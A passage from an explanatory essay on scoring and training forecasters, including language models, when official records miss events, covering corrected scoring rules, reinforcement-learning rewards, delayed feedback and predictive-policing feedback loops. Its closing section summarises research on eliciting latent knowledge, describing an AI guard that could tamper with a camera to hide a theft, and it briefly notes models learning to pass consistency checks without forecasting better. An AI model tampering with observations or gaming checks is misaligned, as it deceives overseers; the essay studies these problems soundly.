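The last column equals the expected scores against what really happened, and lower is still better. Individual corrected scores can fall outside the usual range. A Brier score normally can't be negative, but a forecaster who gives 100 per cent to an attack that the database records gets −0.67. The logarithmic score, for which higher is better, normally can't exceed zero, but the corrected version has no upper limit. A forecast of 99 per cent earns 3.05 for a recorded attack. These bonuses offset the penalties for attacks that the database missed, so only the average over many questions is meaningful.

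For the Brier score, converting the forecast and correcting the score give the same ranking if a is the same for every question. If y is 1 for a recorded event and 0 otherwise, the corrected score is p² − 2py/a + y/a. The converted forecast's score is (ap − y)², which equals a²(p² − 2py/a + y/a²). Apart from the factor a², the two scores differ only in the last term, which doesn't depend on p. If a varies, converting the forecast gives less weight to questions from sources that miss many events, while correcting the score weights every question equally.

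The two methods can rank forecasts differently under the logarithmic score. Multiplying forecasts by the ascertainment rate can reverse their ranking, as it did for the forecasts of 0.79 and 0.6 in an earlier example. Correcting the score keeps the ranking they would have with complete data.

### The cost in extra questions

The corrected score is right on average but varies more from question to question. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give a formula for its variance. When the database has no false entries, the formula becomes

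[q(1 − aq)/a] × [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]²,

where q is the true probability. For p = q = 0.7, it gives these results:

| Ascertainment rate | Standard deviation of one Brier score | Questions needed, relative to complete data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 8.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.82 | 20 |

The last row uses the highest rate consistent with George Washington University's estimate for the measles outbreak on the Utah-Arizona border. At that rate, a tournament that could tell two forecasters apart with 100 questions about well-recorded events would need about 2,000 questions.

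At a rate of 0.6, the correction is still very useful. Over 100 questions about villages like this one, the forecaster who says 0.7 beats the one who says 0.5 about 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.01 per cent under the uncorrected score. With complete data, it would be 98 per cent.

Schultheis and Babbar also tested a corrected version of recall, the share of an item's true tags that appear among a model's top guesses. When too many tags were missing, high variance made the estimate unusable. They prove that no other unbiased correction for yes-or-no labels has a lower variance, so an evaluator who knows only *a* can't reduce the variance without adding bias.

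For questions with more than two answers, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) puts the probability of each recorded answer, given each true one, into a matrix. Multiplying the ordinary scores by the inverse of that matrix gives the corrected ones. If the database records two attacks, for example, and a is 0.6, the corrected score is

(S₂ − 0.8S₁ + 0.16S₀) / 0.36,

where S₂ is what the forecast would have scored had there been exactly two attacks. The division by 0.36 multiplies S₂ by 2.8. For ten recorded attacks, the corresponding factor is 1/0.6¹⁰, or 165, so the method is impractical for large counts.

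Some scores avoid this problem because they depend only on simple features of the forecast. To rank forecasts of the average count by squared error, the evaluator can just divide the published count by a. Ferro corrects a score that uses only the forecast's mean and variance. Naveau and Bessac write out Ferro's correction of the logarithmic score for a normal forecast. On average, measurement error adds its variance to the squared distance between forecast and observation, so the evaluator subtracts that variance. The weighted interval score has no simple correction like these, so an evaluator who wants to use it for an undercounted disease would do better to convert the forecasts.

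### When the assumed rate is wrong

If the true ascertainment rate is a but the evaluator assumes a′, the expected corrected score is what it would be if the event's probability were aq/a′ instead of q. For the village, assuming a rate of 0.5 gives the best expected score to a forecast of 0.42/0.5 = 0.84, so a forecast of 0.9 beats the correct forecast of 0.7 on average. Assuming a rate of 0.75 gives the best expected score to a forecast of 0.56, so 0.5 beats 0.7.

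An assumed rate of 1 gives the ordinary score, which rewards a forecast of 0.42. With any assumed rate between 0.6 and 1, the rewarded forecast is closer to the true 0.7 than 0.42 is. Assuming too low a rate is riskier, because below about 0.43 the rewarded forecast is further from 0.7 than 0.42 is.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) proves that the error in the score shrinks as the estimated rates approach the true ones. Small errors still matter when forecasters are nearly tied. Suppose two forecasters' probabilities differ by ten percentage points on questions like the village one. Assuming a rate of 0.59 instead of 0.60 shifts the gap between their Brier scores by 0.0024 per question. That shift is about four times the October gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench.

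Using a single average recording rate can also leave the worst mistakes uncorrected. In the earlier example, the database recorded 90 per cent of attacks in a city but only 40 per cent in a more dangerous remote district. If the evaluator assumes a rate of 0.65 for both, the corrected score rewards forecasts of 0.69 for the city and 0.43 for the district, which still ranks the city as more dangerous. With separate rates, the score rewards the correct forecasts. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the correction to error rates that differ from case to case, but someone still has to estimate those rates.

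False entries in the database are another problem when events are rare. Suppose the database records 60 per cent of attacks but also lists a false attack on 2 per cent of the villages that were spared. If an evaluator corrects for the missed attacks but ignores the false ones, the best-scoring forecast for a village with a 70 per cent chance of attack is 71 per cent, which is nearly right. For a village with a 1 per cent chance, it is 4.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues give a formula that corrects for both missed and false entries. It works unless the share of attacks missed and the share of spared villages falsely listed add up to exactly 1, in which case the record contains no information about the event.

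### Estimating error rates from the forecasters

Liu and colleagues developed their formula, which they call a surrogate scoring rule, to score people when no outcome is available. It builds on a correction that Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013 for training models on wrongly labelled data. Liu and colleagues use a stand-in answer based on the other participants' forecasts instead of an official record, and they estimate how often that answer is wrong.

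In Liu and Chen's earlier version, this estimate comes from how often a randomly chosen participant answers Yes, how often two both answer Yes to the same question, and how often three do. These three frequencies determine the error rates if participants err independently and the organiser knows whether more or less than half of the events happen. On 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues' scores reflected people's true accuracy better than scores from other methods that don't use outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes combining predictions by giving more weight to those with better surrogate scores.

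This method probably can't reveal how much an official source misses because, like capture-recapture, it depends on independent errors. If all the forecasters have studied the same incomplete database, they will tend to give low probabilities to the same kinds of attack that it leaves out. Their agreement then shows what the database is likely to contain, and the method would treat that as the truth.

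### Scoring against possible truths

Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, propose averaging the ordinary score over what may have happened, given the record. If the database shows an attack on the village, there was one. If it shows none, the probability of an unrecorded attack is 0.28/0.58 = 0.48. The evaluator then adds 48 per cent of the forecast's score for an attack to 52 per cent of its score for no attack.

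For a forecast of 0.7, the score is 0.09 if the record shows an attack and 0.297 if it doesn't, which again averages 0.21. The standard deviation is only 0.10, compared with 0.33 for the corrected score. Naveau and Bessac prove that this approach never has a higher variance than Ferro's. In Bessac and Naveau's simulations, it also distinguished between forecasts better than commonly used scores did.

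The lower variance comes from extra information. To calculate the 0.48, the evaluator needs to know that the village had a 70 per cent chance of attack, which is what the forecasters are trying to estimate. An evaluator who believed the chance was 50 per cent would put the probability of an unrecorded attack at 0.29. A forecast of 0.59 would then score best on average, and a forecaster who said 0.5 would beat one who correctly said 0.7. The corrected score avoids this problem because it uses only the ascertainment rate.

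For counts, the evaluator can draw many possible true counts and score every forecast against each one. Simply scattering the draws around the published figure, or around that figure divided by a, would repeat the mistake that Brehmer and Gneiting identified. Suppose a is 0.6 and the true count is Poisson with a mean of 100, and therefore a standard deviation of 10. If the evaluator treats every true count as equally likely before seeing the record, the draws will have a standard deviation of about 15 across many months, and the score will favour forecasts that are too wide.

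### A leaderboard over a range of rates

An evaluator who isn't sure of the ascertainment rate can calculate the corrected score for several plausible rates and report only the rankings that hold for all of them. In the earlier example, the database records 60 per cent of attacks. Anna correctly forecasts a 90 per cent chance of attack for half the villages and 50 per cent for the rest, while Ben always says 42 per cent. A third forecaster, Carla, says 70 per cent for the more dangerous villages and 40 per cent for the others.

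The evaluator doesn't know the true rate, but a survey suggests it is between 0.55 and 0.75. The table gives the expected Brier scores, leaving out chance variation.

| Forecaster | No correction | Rate of 0.75 | Rate of 0.65 | Rate of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.314 | 0.242 | 0.198 | 0.137 |
| Ben | 0.244 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.299 |
| Carla | 0.247 | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.183 |

Ben comes first without a correction but last with any rate in the survey's range. Carla beats Anna if the rate is above 0.67 and loses to her if it is lower. The evaluator can therefore report that Anna and Carla are both better than Ben, but not which of the two is better.

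The evaluator only needs to check the two ends of the range. The difference between two forecasters' corrected Brier scores is linear in 1/a, so a forecaster who leads at both ends leads everywhere in between. If the two kinds of village could have different rates, the evaluator would check all four combinations of the highest and lowest values. Anna and Carla still beat Ben in all four.

An evaluator who uses random draws should draw one rate and apply it to all the questions from a source. Drawing a new rate for each question would make the errors cancel out and hide that the whole leaderboard depends on the same unknown rate. If every rate from 0.55 to 0.75 were equally likely, Anna would beat Carla in about 62 per cent of draws, but the survey may not support the assumption that they are equally likely.

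### Consistency checks

Some tests of forecasters don't need outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance to a candidate winning an election and a 50 per cent chance to that candidate not winning has made an error, whoever wins. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) measure such errors by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They ran ten kinds of check on eight language models available in 2024 and compared the results with the models' Brier scores.

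The best check compared the probability of two events both happening with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent had a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions. Combining all ten checks gave correlations from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

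These correlations come from a small set of models and arise partly because stronger models are better at most things. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. They also warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

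Consistency checks can't detect an undercount, because the probabilities of recorded attacks follow the laws of probability too. Suppose two villages each have an independent 70 per cent chance of attack, and the database independently records 60 per cent of attacks. A forecaster predicting what the database will record gives 0.42 for each village, 0.1764 for both and 0.6636 for at least one. These figures pass every check, because 0.1764 equals 0.42 × 0.42, and 0.1764 + 0.6636 equals 0.42 + 0.42. Correct probabilities for the attacks themselves would pass too. The checks would catch only a careless adjustment for the undercount, such as also multiplying the 30 per cent chance of no attack by 0.6, since 0.42 and 0.18 don't add up to 1.

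### Who chooses the ascertainment rate

One objection to corrected scores is that the winner can depend on the evaluator's model. Anna wins the leaderboard at an assumed rate of 0.65 and Carla wins at 0.75, and a reasonable person could choose either rate. A company running its own benchmark could choose the rate that puts its system first. Official figures have errors, but the evaluator can't adjust them after seeing the forecasts.

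This is a good reason not to let corrected scores alone settle bets or prizes, but a weaker reason to prefer the ordinary score as a measure of how well someone predicts the world. Using the ordinary score this way assumes an ascertainment rate of 1, which is less plausible for the 2025 measles outbreaks than any of the published estimates.

Evaluators can limit their influence by fixing the rules before anyone submits a forecast. They could name the survey that will supply the rate, the range they will use and the date of the final calculation. Naming a method is safer than naming a number because the rate can change during the season, or new data can change its estimate, as happened with flu deaths in 2017–18.

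Fixing the recording rate in advance also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. If the rules assume that the database records 50 per cent of attacks and a forecaster knows that it records 60 per cent, the forecaster gets the best expected score for a village with a 70 per cent chance of attack by reporting 84 per cent. The forecaster still benefits from knowing the database's errors, and now also benefits from the evaluator's. A later survey by people with no stake in the result would be harder to exploit, provided that forecasters can't predict its errors.

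A platform could also publish the ordinary score next to the corrected one, for people who need forecasts of the official figure itself. But no single forecast can do best on both scores. In the village example, the best forecast is 42 per cent under the ordinary score and 70 per cent under the corrected one. The platform would therefore have to ask separately whether the database will record an attack and whether an attack will happen.

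## Training models on undercounted outcomes

A developer can also train forecasters on the score used to rank them. If the questions resolve on a database that misses events, training teaches the model to leave those events out of its forecasts, even if nobody intended that.

### From a resolved question to a reward

The developer gives the model a question and only the information that existed before some date, and the model reasons about it and gives a probability. When the outcome is known, a program scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The score becomes the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the reasoning that led to high rewards more likely.

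Many recent systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better, and the model's four answers to the village question put the probability of an attack at 80, 60, 50 and 30 per cent. The armed group attacks the village, but the database misses the attack and the question resolves No. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.25 and −0.09, with an average of −0.335. Training makes the reasoning behind 50 and 30 per cent more likely and the reasoning behind 80 per cent much less likely, although 80 per cent was closest to what happened.

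*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that a program had generated from news articles. The reward was the logarithmic score. On 293 questions from Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score by 27 per cent, from 0.247 to 0.179, and halved its calibration error. On 500 generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19 per cent.

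Turtel and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide the outcomes from later news, and dropped any question it could not resolve with high confidence. They write that its errors "introduce noise", though they also list possible biases and gaps in coverage among the study's limitations. Even errors equally common in both directions change what the trained model learns. If the resolver gets 5 per cent of true Yes answers and 5 per cent of true No answers wrong, an event with a 70 per cent chance resolves Yes 68 per cent of the time. If outcomes instead come from a database that misses 40 per cent of events, the same event resolves Yes only 42 per cent of the time.

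*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily cycle for training models on events as they unfold. The cycle begins at 20:00 with 500 questions due to resolve the next day. A model searches the web and makes forecasts, and the system stores its work. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers, assigns the rewards (the negative Brier score) and updates the model. Three small open models generally improved over eight days.

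On average, 35.65 per cent of the questions had no retrievable answer within the one-day limit, and the system discarded them. Han and colleagues regret the wasted training data, but discarding questions can also introduce bias. Suppose the questions ask whether each of 100 villages was attacked, and a conflict database has recorded attacks in 42 of them. If it confirms all 42 attacks by the next evening, but confirms the absence of an attack in only half of the other villages, 71 questions remain and 59 per cent of them resolve Yes. The one-day limit also means that the reward is based on early figures even if the source later revises them.

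In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. They used 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. On later events, the model's multi-outcome Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

Ye and colleagues define the outcome as whatever the question's resolution criterion determines. They attribute a model's shortfall partly to missing evidence and partly to drawing the wrong probability from the evidence it had. Both parts are measured against the probability of the resolved outcome, so a model with no shortfall would still give the village 42 per cent.

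Another October system has a similar target. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. The agent narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 per cent of the cost. They call the outcomes "verified", which for a Polymarket question about measles would mean that they appeared on the CDC's counter. About three quarters of the training questions concern politics, cryptocurrency or finance, where undercounts are probably rare. Undercounting would matter more if developers trained on more questions about disease, crime or conflict.

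### Why more data does not help

Under a Brier or logarithmic reward, as under the ordinary scores, the best forecast for the village is 0.42, the probability of a recorded attack. Training on more questions brings the model closer to that number. Over 100 questions about such villages, the share of Yes answers has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points around 42 per cent. Over 10,000 questions, this falls to 0.5 points, so the share is even less likely to be near 70 per cent by chance.

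This would look like progress on a test of new questions from the same database. If a model began by correctly forecasting 70 per cent and learned to forecast 42 per cent, its Brier score would improve from 0.322 to 0.244, or by 24 per cent. It would become perfectly calibrated against the database without learning anything new about the villages. There is little reason to think this explains the gain in *Future-as-Label*, whose questions cover subjects such as politics, economics and corporate decisions.

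The training algorithm can add its own distortion. GRPO normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which probability earns the best reward. It made forecasts too extreme in their tests, so they removed it. An undercount could change the direction of this distortion. If the division pushes probabilities above one half towards 1 and those below one half towards 0, it would raise a forecast for the village when the model is trained on a complete database and lower it when the model is trained on the incomplete one.

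Training also affects what a model looks for. Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles their system had collected before and after training. The articles collected after training improved each model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. If a model is trained on an incomplete database, the most useful articles for its score are those that help predict what the database contains. The model might therefore learn to ignore local radio reports of attacks that the database rarely records.

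A developer who knows the ascertainment rate could use a corrected score as the reward, which would make 70 per cent the best forecast again. But corrected scores vary more from question to question, and training is already sensitive to randomness in outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a test with maths problems whose answers lie between 0 and 100. The researchers replaced each answer with a random draw of 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100, to imitate an event that either happens or doesn't. The added randomness was harmful in most cases, and training on these results rarely beat rewarding replies only for being in the right format.

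### Mixing sources

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions from two conflict databases, one that records 90 per cent of attacks and another that records 50 per cent. If every village has a 70 per cent chance of attack, the chance of a recorded attack is 63 per cent in the first database and 35 per cent in the second. When the questions don't indicate which database will be used to resolve them, the model's best forecast is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of questions from each database. That is 49 per cent for an equal mix and 57 per cent if the more complete database supplies four fifths of the questions. The developer's choice of data therefore changes the forecast, even though the chance of attack is 70 per cent in both cases.

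A model that reads the resolution rules can do better, because the rules usually name the data source. Afifi and colleagues' agent receives these rules with every question, so it could in principle learn how much to lower its forecasts for each database.

This training does not determine what the model will forecast for a third database. It might forecast 63 per cent because the new source resembles the first one, 35 per cent because it resembles the second, or something in between. If the new database is complete, all of these forecasts are too low.

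A model that forecasts 35 per cent for the less complete database in training may have learned that the database misses half of all attacks, or that attacks in those places are fairly rare. It earns the same reward either way. But with a complete database, a model that had learned attacks are rare would still forecast 35 per cent, when the correct forecast is 70, which it would reach if it had learned about the missing attacks instead.

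The name of the source may not be enough either, because ascertainment rates can vary within one police database. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and to have the police accept their reports. Police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

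Disease data raise the same issue. In *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on monthly reports of 79 diseases from the Chinese and US surveillance systems. Doctors are unlikely to detect and report all of these diseases equally well.

Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, tested a model on a surveillance system it had not been trained on. The model, EpiMap-LLM, receives information about how each system reports. When trained on daily COVID-19 data, it had an average error of 5.3 on weekly influenza admissions in the United States, compared with 3.7 for a version trained on the influenza data. The disease and the reporting interval also changed, so the difference in how the two systems record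 cases may explain only part of the 42 per cent increase.

### When No means "not yet"

A developer who wants to train quickly has to collect answers soon after each deadline. At that point, a No can mean that nothing happened, that a report is still on its way, or that no report will ever come. If half of the database's eventual entries have arrived, the village question resolves Yes with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Waiting for the rest raises this to at most 0.42.

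Online advertisers faced this problem years earlier. They want to predict who will buy after clicking an advertisement, but a purchase may come weeks later, so recent clicks look less successful than they are. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) uses one model to estimate the chance that a person ever buys and another to estimate how long buyers take.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the delays in this method follow an exponential distribution. If p is the chance of an eventual purchase and λ is the rate at which buyers complete it, the probability of seeing no purchase after t days is

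(1 − p) + p × exp(−λt).

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but haven't yet. Suppose 10 per cent of people eventually buy, half of them within a week. Someone who has not bought after one day still has a 9.1 per cent chance of buying, so their No is barely evidence that they never will. After four weeks the chance is 0.7 per cent, and the developer can treat the No as nearly final. After training, the developer discards the delay model and keeps the one that predicts purchases.

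Later researchers relaxed or replaced parts of this method. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the assumption that delays follow a particular curve. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020), Yasui and Fujita instead weight each training example, and report better results than an existing method in offline and live tests.

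When half of the village's entries have arrived, 21 per cent of answers are Yes and 79 per cent are No, but the final shares will be 42 and 58 per cent. The developer therefore gives each Yes a weight of 42/21 = 2 and each No a weight of 58/79 = 0.73. This removes the effect of the delay, but the model still learns the final recorded share of 42 per cent.

Positive-unlabelled learning can also correct for permanent loss. It treats a recorded event as a definite Yes and everything else as unknown. If *a* is the same for every attack, the developer can divide the model's forecast by *a*. When *a* is 0.6, for example, a forecast of 0.42 becomes 0.7.

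The developer still has to estimate *a*, and one shortcut is to average the model's output over the recorded events. This works when the available information identifies real cases with certainty, as with a disease that has unmistakable signs, because the model's output for a real case then equals *a*. It fails for forecasts because the events are still uncertain. If every village has a 70 per cent chance of attack and *a* is 0.6, the model's output is 0.42 for every village. The shortcut then estimates *a* as 0.42, and dividing by that turns every forecast into 100 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs outside evidence about the ascertainment rate.

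### When forecasts change what people record

Officials may use a forecast to decide where to look for events, which changes how many they find. Researchers have studied this feedback loop most closely in predictive policing. PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other US cities used, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict where crimes would happen. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats Haskins's explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police, however, find many crimes only where they patrol.

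*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac of what would happen if Oakland used PredPol to find drug crime. Lum and Isaac used public health data to create a synthetic population of likely drug users. When police in the simulation fed the incidents they discovered back into PredPol, it repeatedly sent them to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the true crime rate.

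Ensign and colleagues then used a simple model to prove why this happens. Each day one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, chosen at random in proportion to the incidents recorded in each so far. Incidents can be recorded only in the neighbourhood the officer visits. If crime is equally common in both and each starts with one recorded incident, the officer's time is equally likely to settle at any split between them. If visits find a crime 10 per cent of the time in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

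Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the officer is. Suppose the rates are 10 per cent in neighbourhood A and 30 per cent in neighbourhood B, so A has a quarter of the crime. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on incidents police discover | Long-run share of visits to A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |
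| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

The proposed remedy is to give less weight to incidents that police discover in neighbourhoods they visit often. This cancels the effect of the extra visits and lets the system learn the true rates.

Later studies have also relied on simulation. *FairSense* (2025) models a city where police are more likely to discover incidents near predicted hotspots. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which is set in Baltimore, patrols became less evenly spread after about a year. The study measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that police detected, which was possible because the crimes were simulated. A real police force doesn't know how many crimes it missed.

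Disease forecasts could create a similar loop. Suppose two districts each have 100 infections and would each normally record 30. A model predicts more cases in the first district, so the health department sends mobile testing there and records 50. The forecast appears correct, and a model trained on the new figures would again predict more cases in that district. A low forecast could have the opposite effect if officials responded by closing a laboratory, because fewer infections would then be recorded.

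The evidence for such loops comes from policing, not from deployed AI forecasters. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on past events, which its forecasts could not affect, and did not evaluate what happens after deployment. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems future research needs to address.

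### Models that allow for the recording process

Some researchers build information about data collection into the forecasting model itself. The designs with the best evidence deal with revisions and delays.

In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) trained a small economic forecasting model without using any revised data. They trained it first on artificial series, then on series generated by economic models fitted only to the data vintages available at the time. In a real-time test on US data, it beat a simple benchmark for about 80 per cent of the combinations of series and forecast horizon. It also matched or beat Chronos-2, a model with 120 times as many parameters. The two models differ in design as well as training data, so this comparison doesn't show how much the vintages contributed.

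Tests of EpiMap-LLM give more direct evidence that information about reporting helps. The model's average error on influenza admissions was 3.73, compared with 4.34 for the best competing model. When Hu and colleagues removed the component that describes the reporting system, the error rose to 5.14. They also tested whether the model could use the incomplete figures first published to predict rises in admissions of at least 20 per cent over two weeks. It predicted 72 per cent of these surges, compared with 48 per cent for the best competitor.

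Hu and colleagues did not compare EpiMap-LLM with methods designed to correct for reporting delays. Models that treat incomplete figures as complete are easy to beat, and even a chain ladder might have come much closer to EpiMap-LLM's accuracy. The researchers also scored the forecasts against surveillance data, so the results don't show whether the model can account for patients who never enter the record.

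Ahmed's revision-aware model, from September 2026, has less support. In a first run on artificial data, a simple version with access to past revisions predicted the later figure slightly better than one without, with average errors of 0.717 and 0.748. In a larger set of runs with five random seeds, the version with access did worse, with an average error of 1.231 compared with 1.007.

A model that explicitly included a reporting error that shrinks as figures age did best in those runs, at 0.918, but Ahmed had generated the data with that kind of error. Ahmed has not yet run the planned tests on real economic data or with a large pretrained model. The results show no consistent benefit from the simple version, and the full design remains untested.

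Memon and colleagues propose a design that could also represent outcomes that are never recorded. Their epidemic "world model" has a hidden state, which includes true infections, and a separate observation process that turns that state into recorded cases and admissions. Government policy can affect both. More testing could therefore raise recorded cases in the model without raising infections, a distinction that a feedback loop hides.

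Memon and colleagues' experiments don't test that distinction. They fine-tuned a language model to predict trends in recorded COVID-19 hospitalisations, then used it to simulate different policies. Policies chosen by GPT-4o-mini reduced hospitalisations by 46.5 per cent in the simulation, compared with the actual fall of 37.1 per cent. Part of the difference could come from errors in the simulation. The researchers also acknowledge that true infections, behaviour and reporting are hard to separate using the available data.

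Adding an observation process to a model isn't enough to estimate how many events the record misses. An AI forecaster with this design would still need an outside estimate of the ascertainment rate, as Stoner and colleagues' tuberculosis model did.

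## Testing whether a model predicts the record or the world

Suppose 1,000 people in a province catch measles in March, and someone asks three AI models how many cases the ministry will eventually record for that month. All three correctly answer 600, but they reach that number in different ways.

A record-only model predicts 600 recorded measles cases because the ministry recorded about 600 in similar months. It has no separate estimate of how many people will fall ill. A two-step model estimates that 1,000 people will catch measles and that the ministry will record 60 per cent of them, so it also predicts 600. A blended model has taken in figures for infections and for recorded cases without keeping them apart, and it predicts their average. The blended model in this example also underestimates the outbreak, because its figures are about 750 infections and 450 recorded cases, which happen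 to average 600.

Any scoring rule gives the three models the same score, because a score depends only on the forecast and the answer. Asking more questions about the ministry's figures won't distinguish the record-only model from the two-step model as long as the ministry keeps recording 60 per cent of cases. The blended model would probably make more mistakes on those questions, but its worse score wouldn't show that it had confused the two counts. Training on official answers rewards any method that predicts the record, so a high score isn't evidence of a two-step model.

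### Blended figures and copied forecasts

The best evidence of blending comes from *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for past quarterly figures on growth in gross domestic product (GDP), inflation, industrial production and unemployment. The model had no web search. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For GDP growth, they asked separately for the first published figure and the fully revised one.

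They then looked for the weighted average of the two published figures that best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the best match was an average with 59 per cent of the weight on the revised figure and 41 per cent on the first. When they asked for the first figure, the weights were 66 per cent on the first and 34 per cent on the revised. If an agency first reported growth of 2 per cent and later revised it to 4, these weights would give answers of about 3.2 per cent for the revised figure and 2.7 for the first, a gap only a quarter the size of the real revision.

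Some of this may be vague recall of GDP rather than confusion between the two published figures. The model missed many of the quarterly swings, and a model that recalled only the general course of the economy would give answers that resemble both figures, because both follow that course. The study also tested recall of the past, not forecasting, and both figures are official records. It shows that a model can mix two versions of a record, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that models also mix the record with the truth.

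A different worry is that a model may simply repeat other people's forecasts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had GPT-5 and three other models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official release. They compared the estimates with forecasts from regional Federal Reserve banks and with Bloomberg's survey of professional forecasters, and found no evidence of copying in three tests:

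- The models' last estimates differed from the Bloomberg consensus by a median of 0.42 times the usual surprise on release day. They were no closer in the final six hours than a day earlier.
- Daily changes in the models' estimates hardly moved with changes in the published forecasts. The median correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.11, while copying would give 0.8 to 1.
- GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around the times when the Federal Reserve banks updated their forecasts.

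The comparison with Bloomberg is the weaker one, because its consensus is behind a paywall and the models could not easily have copied it. The results still suggest that the models made their own estimates, but they don't show what the models were estimating. Zhao and colleagues scored the forecasts against the first official figure, which for GDP is the "advance" estimate that the agency later revises. A record-only model and a two-step model could both forecast that figure without copying anyone.

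When GPT-5 kept forecasting for five days after a release, its estimates moved to the official figure within a day. For March 2026 unemployment, they went from between 4.40 and 4.45 per cent to the published 4.3 per cent. This was the right response, because the question asked for the official rate. But that rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, so a two-step model asked about actual unemployment would still be slightly uncertain after the release.

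Nobody appears to have published an experiment that asks language models for both the reported count and the true count of the same events. The closest study, *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), used human experts' judgments to estimate the plausible number of deaths behind each figure in a conflict database. The estimated undercount was proportionally larger for events with fewer recorded deaths. At about 23,000 recorded deaths, the average estimate equalled the recorded figure.

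### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model might have a good estimate of the true count and still answer with the recorded one. AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of training a model to report what it believes instead of what an evaluator would accept.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe even after a thief has taken it. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers want it to disclose the tampering when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

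The obvious method is to train the system on questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that this could produce either a "direct translator", which reports the system's own understanding of what happened, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Both get the same training score if the people who supply the answers never make mistakes, but any mistakes favour the human simulator, which reproduces them.

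For a model trained on a conflict database, the database corresponds to the camera. To predict which attacks the database will list, the model may represent both the attacks and journalists' access to each district. Asked whether there was an attack, it could report its own estimate or what someone who had read only the database would conclude. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano and colleagues assume that the system understands what happened to the diamond, whereas a model that predicts only the record has no estimate of the true count to report. A tester therefore has to check both whether the model has such an estimate and whether it reports it.

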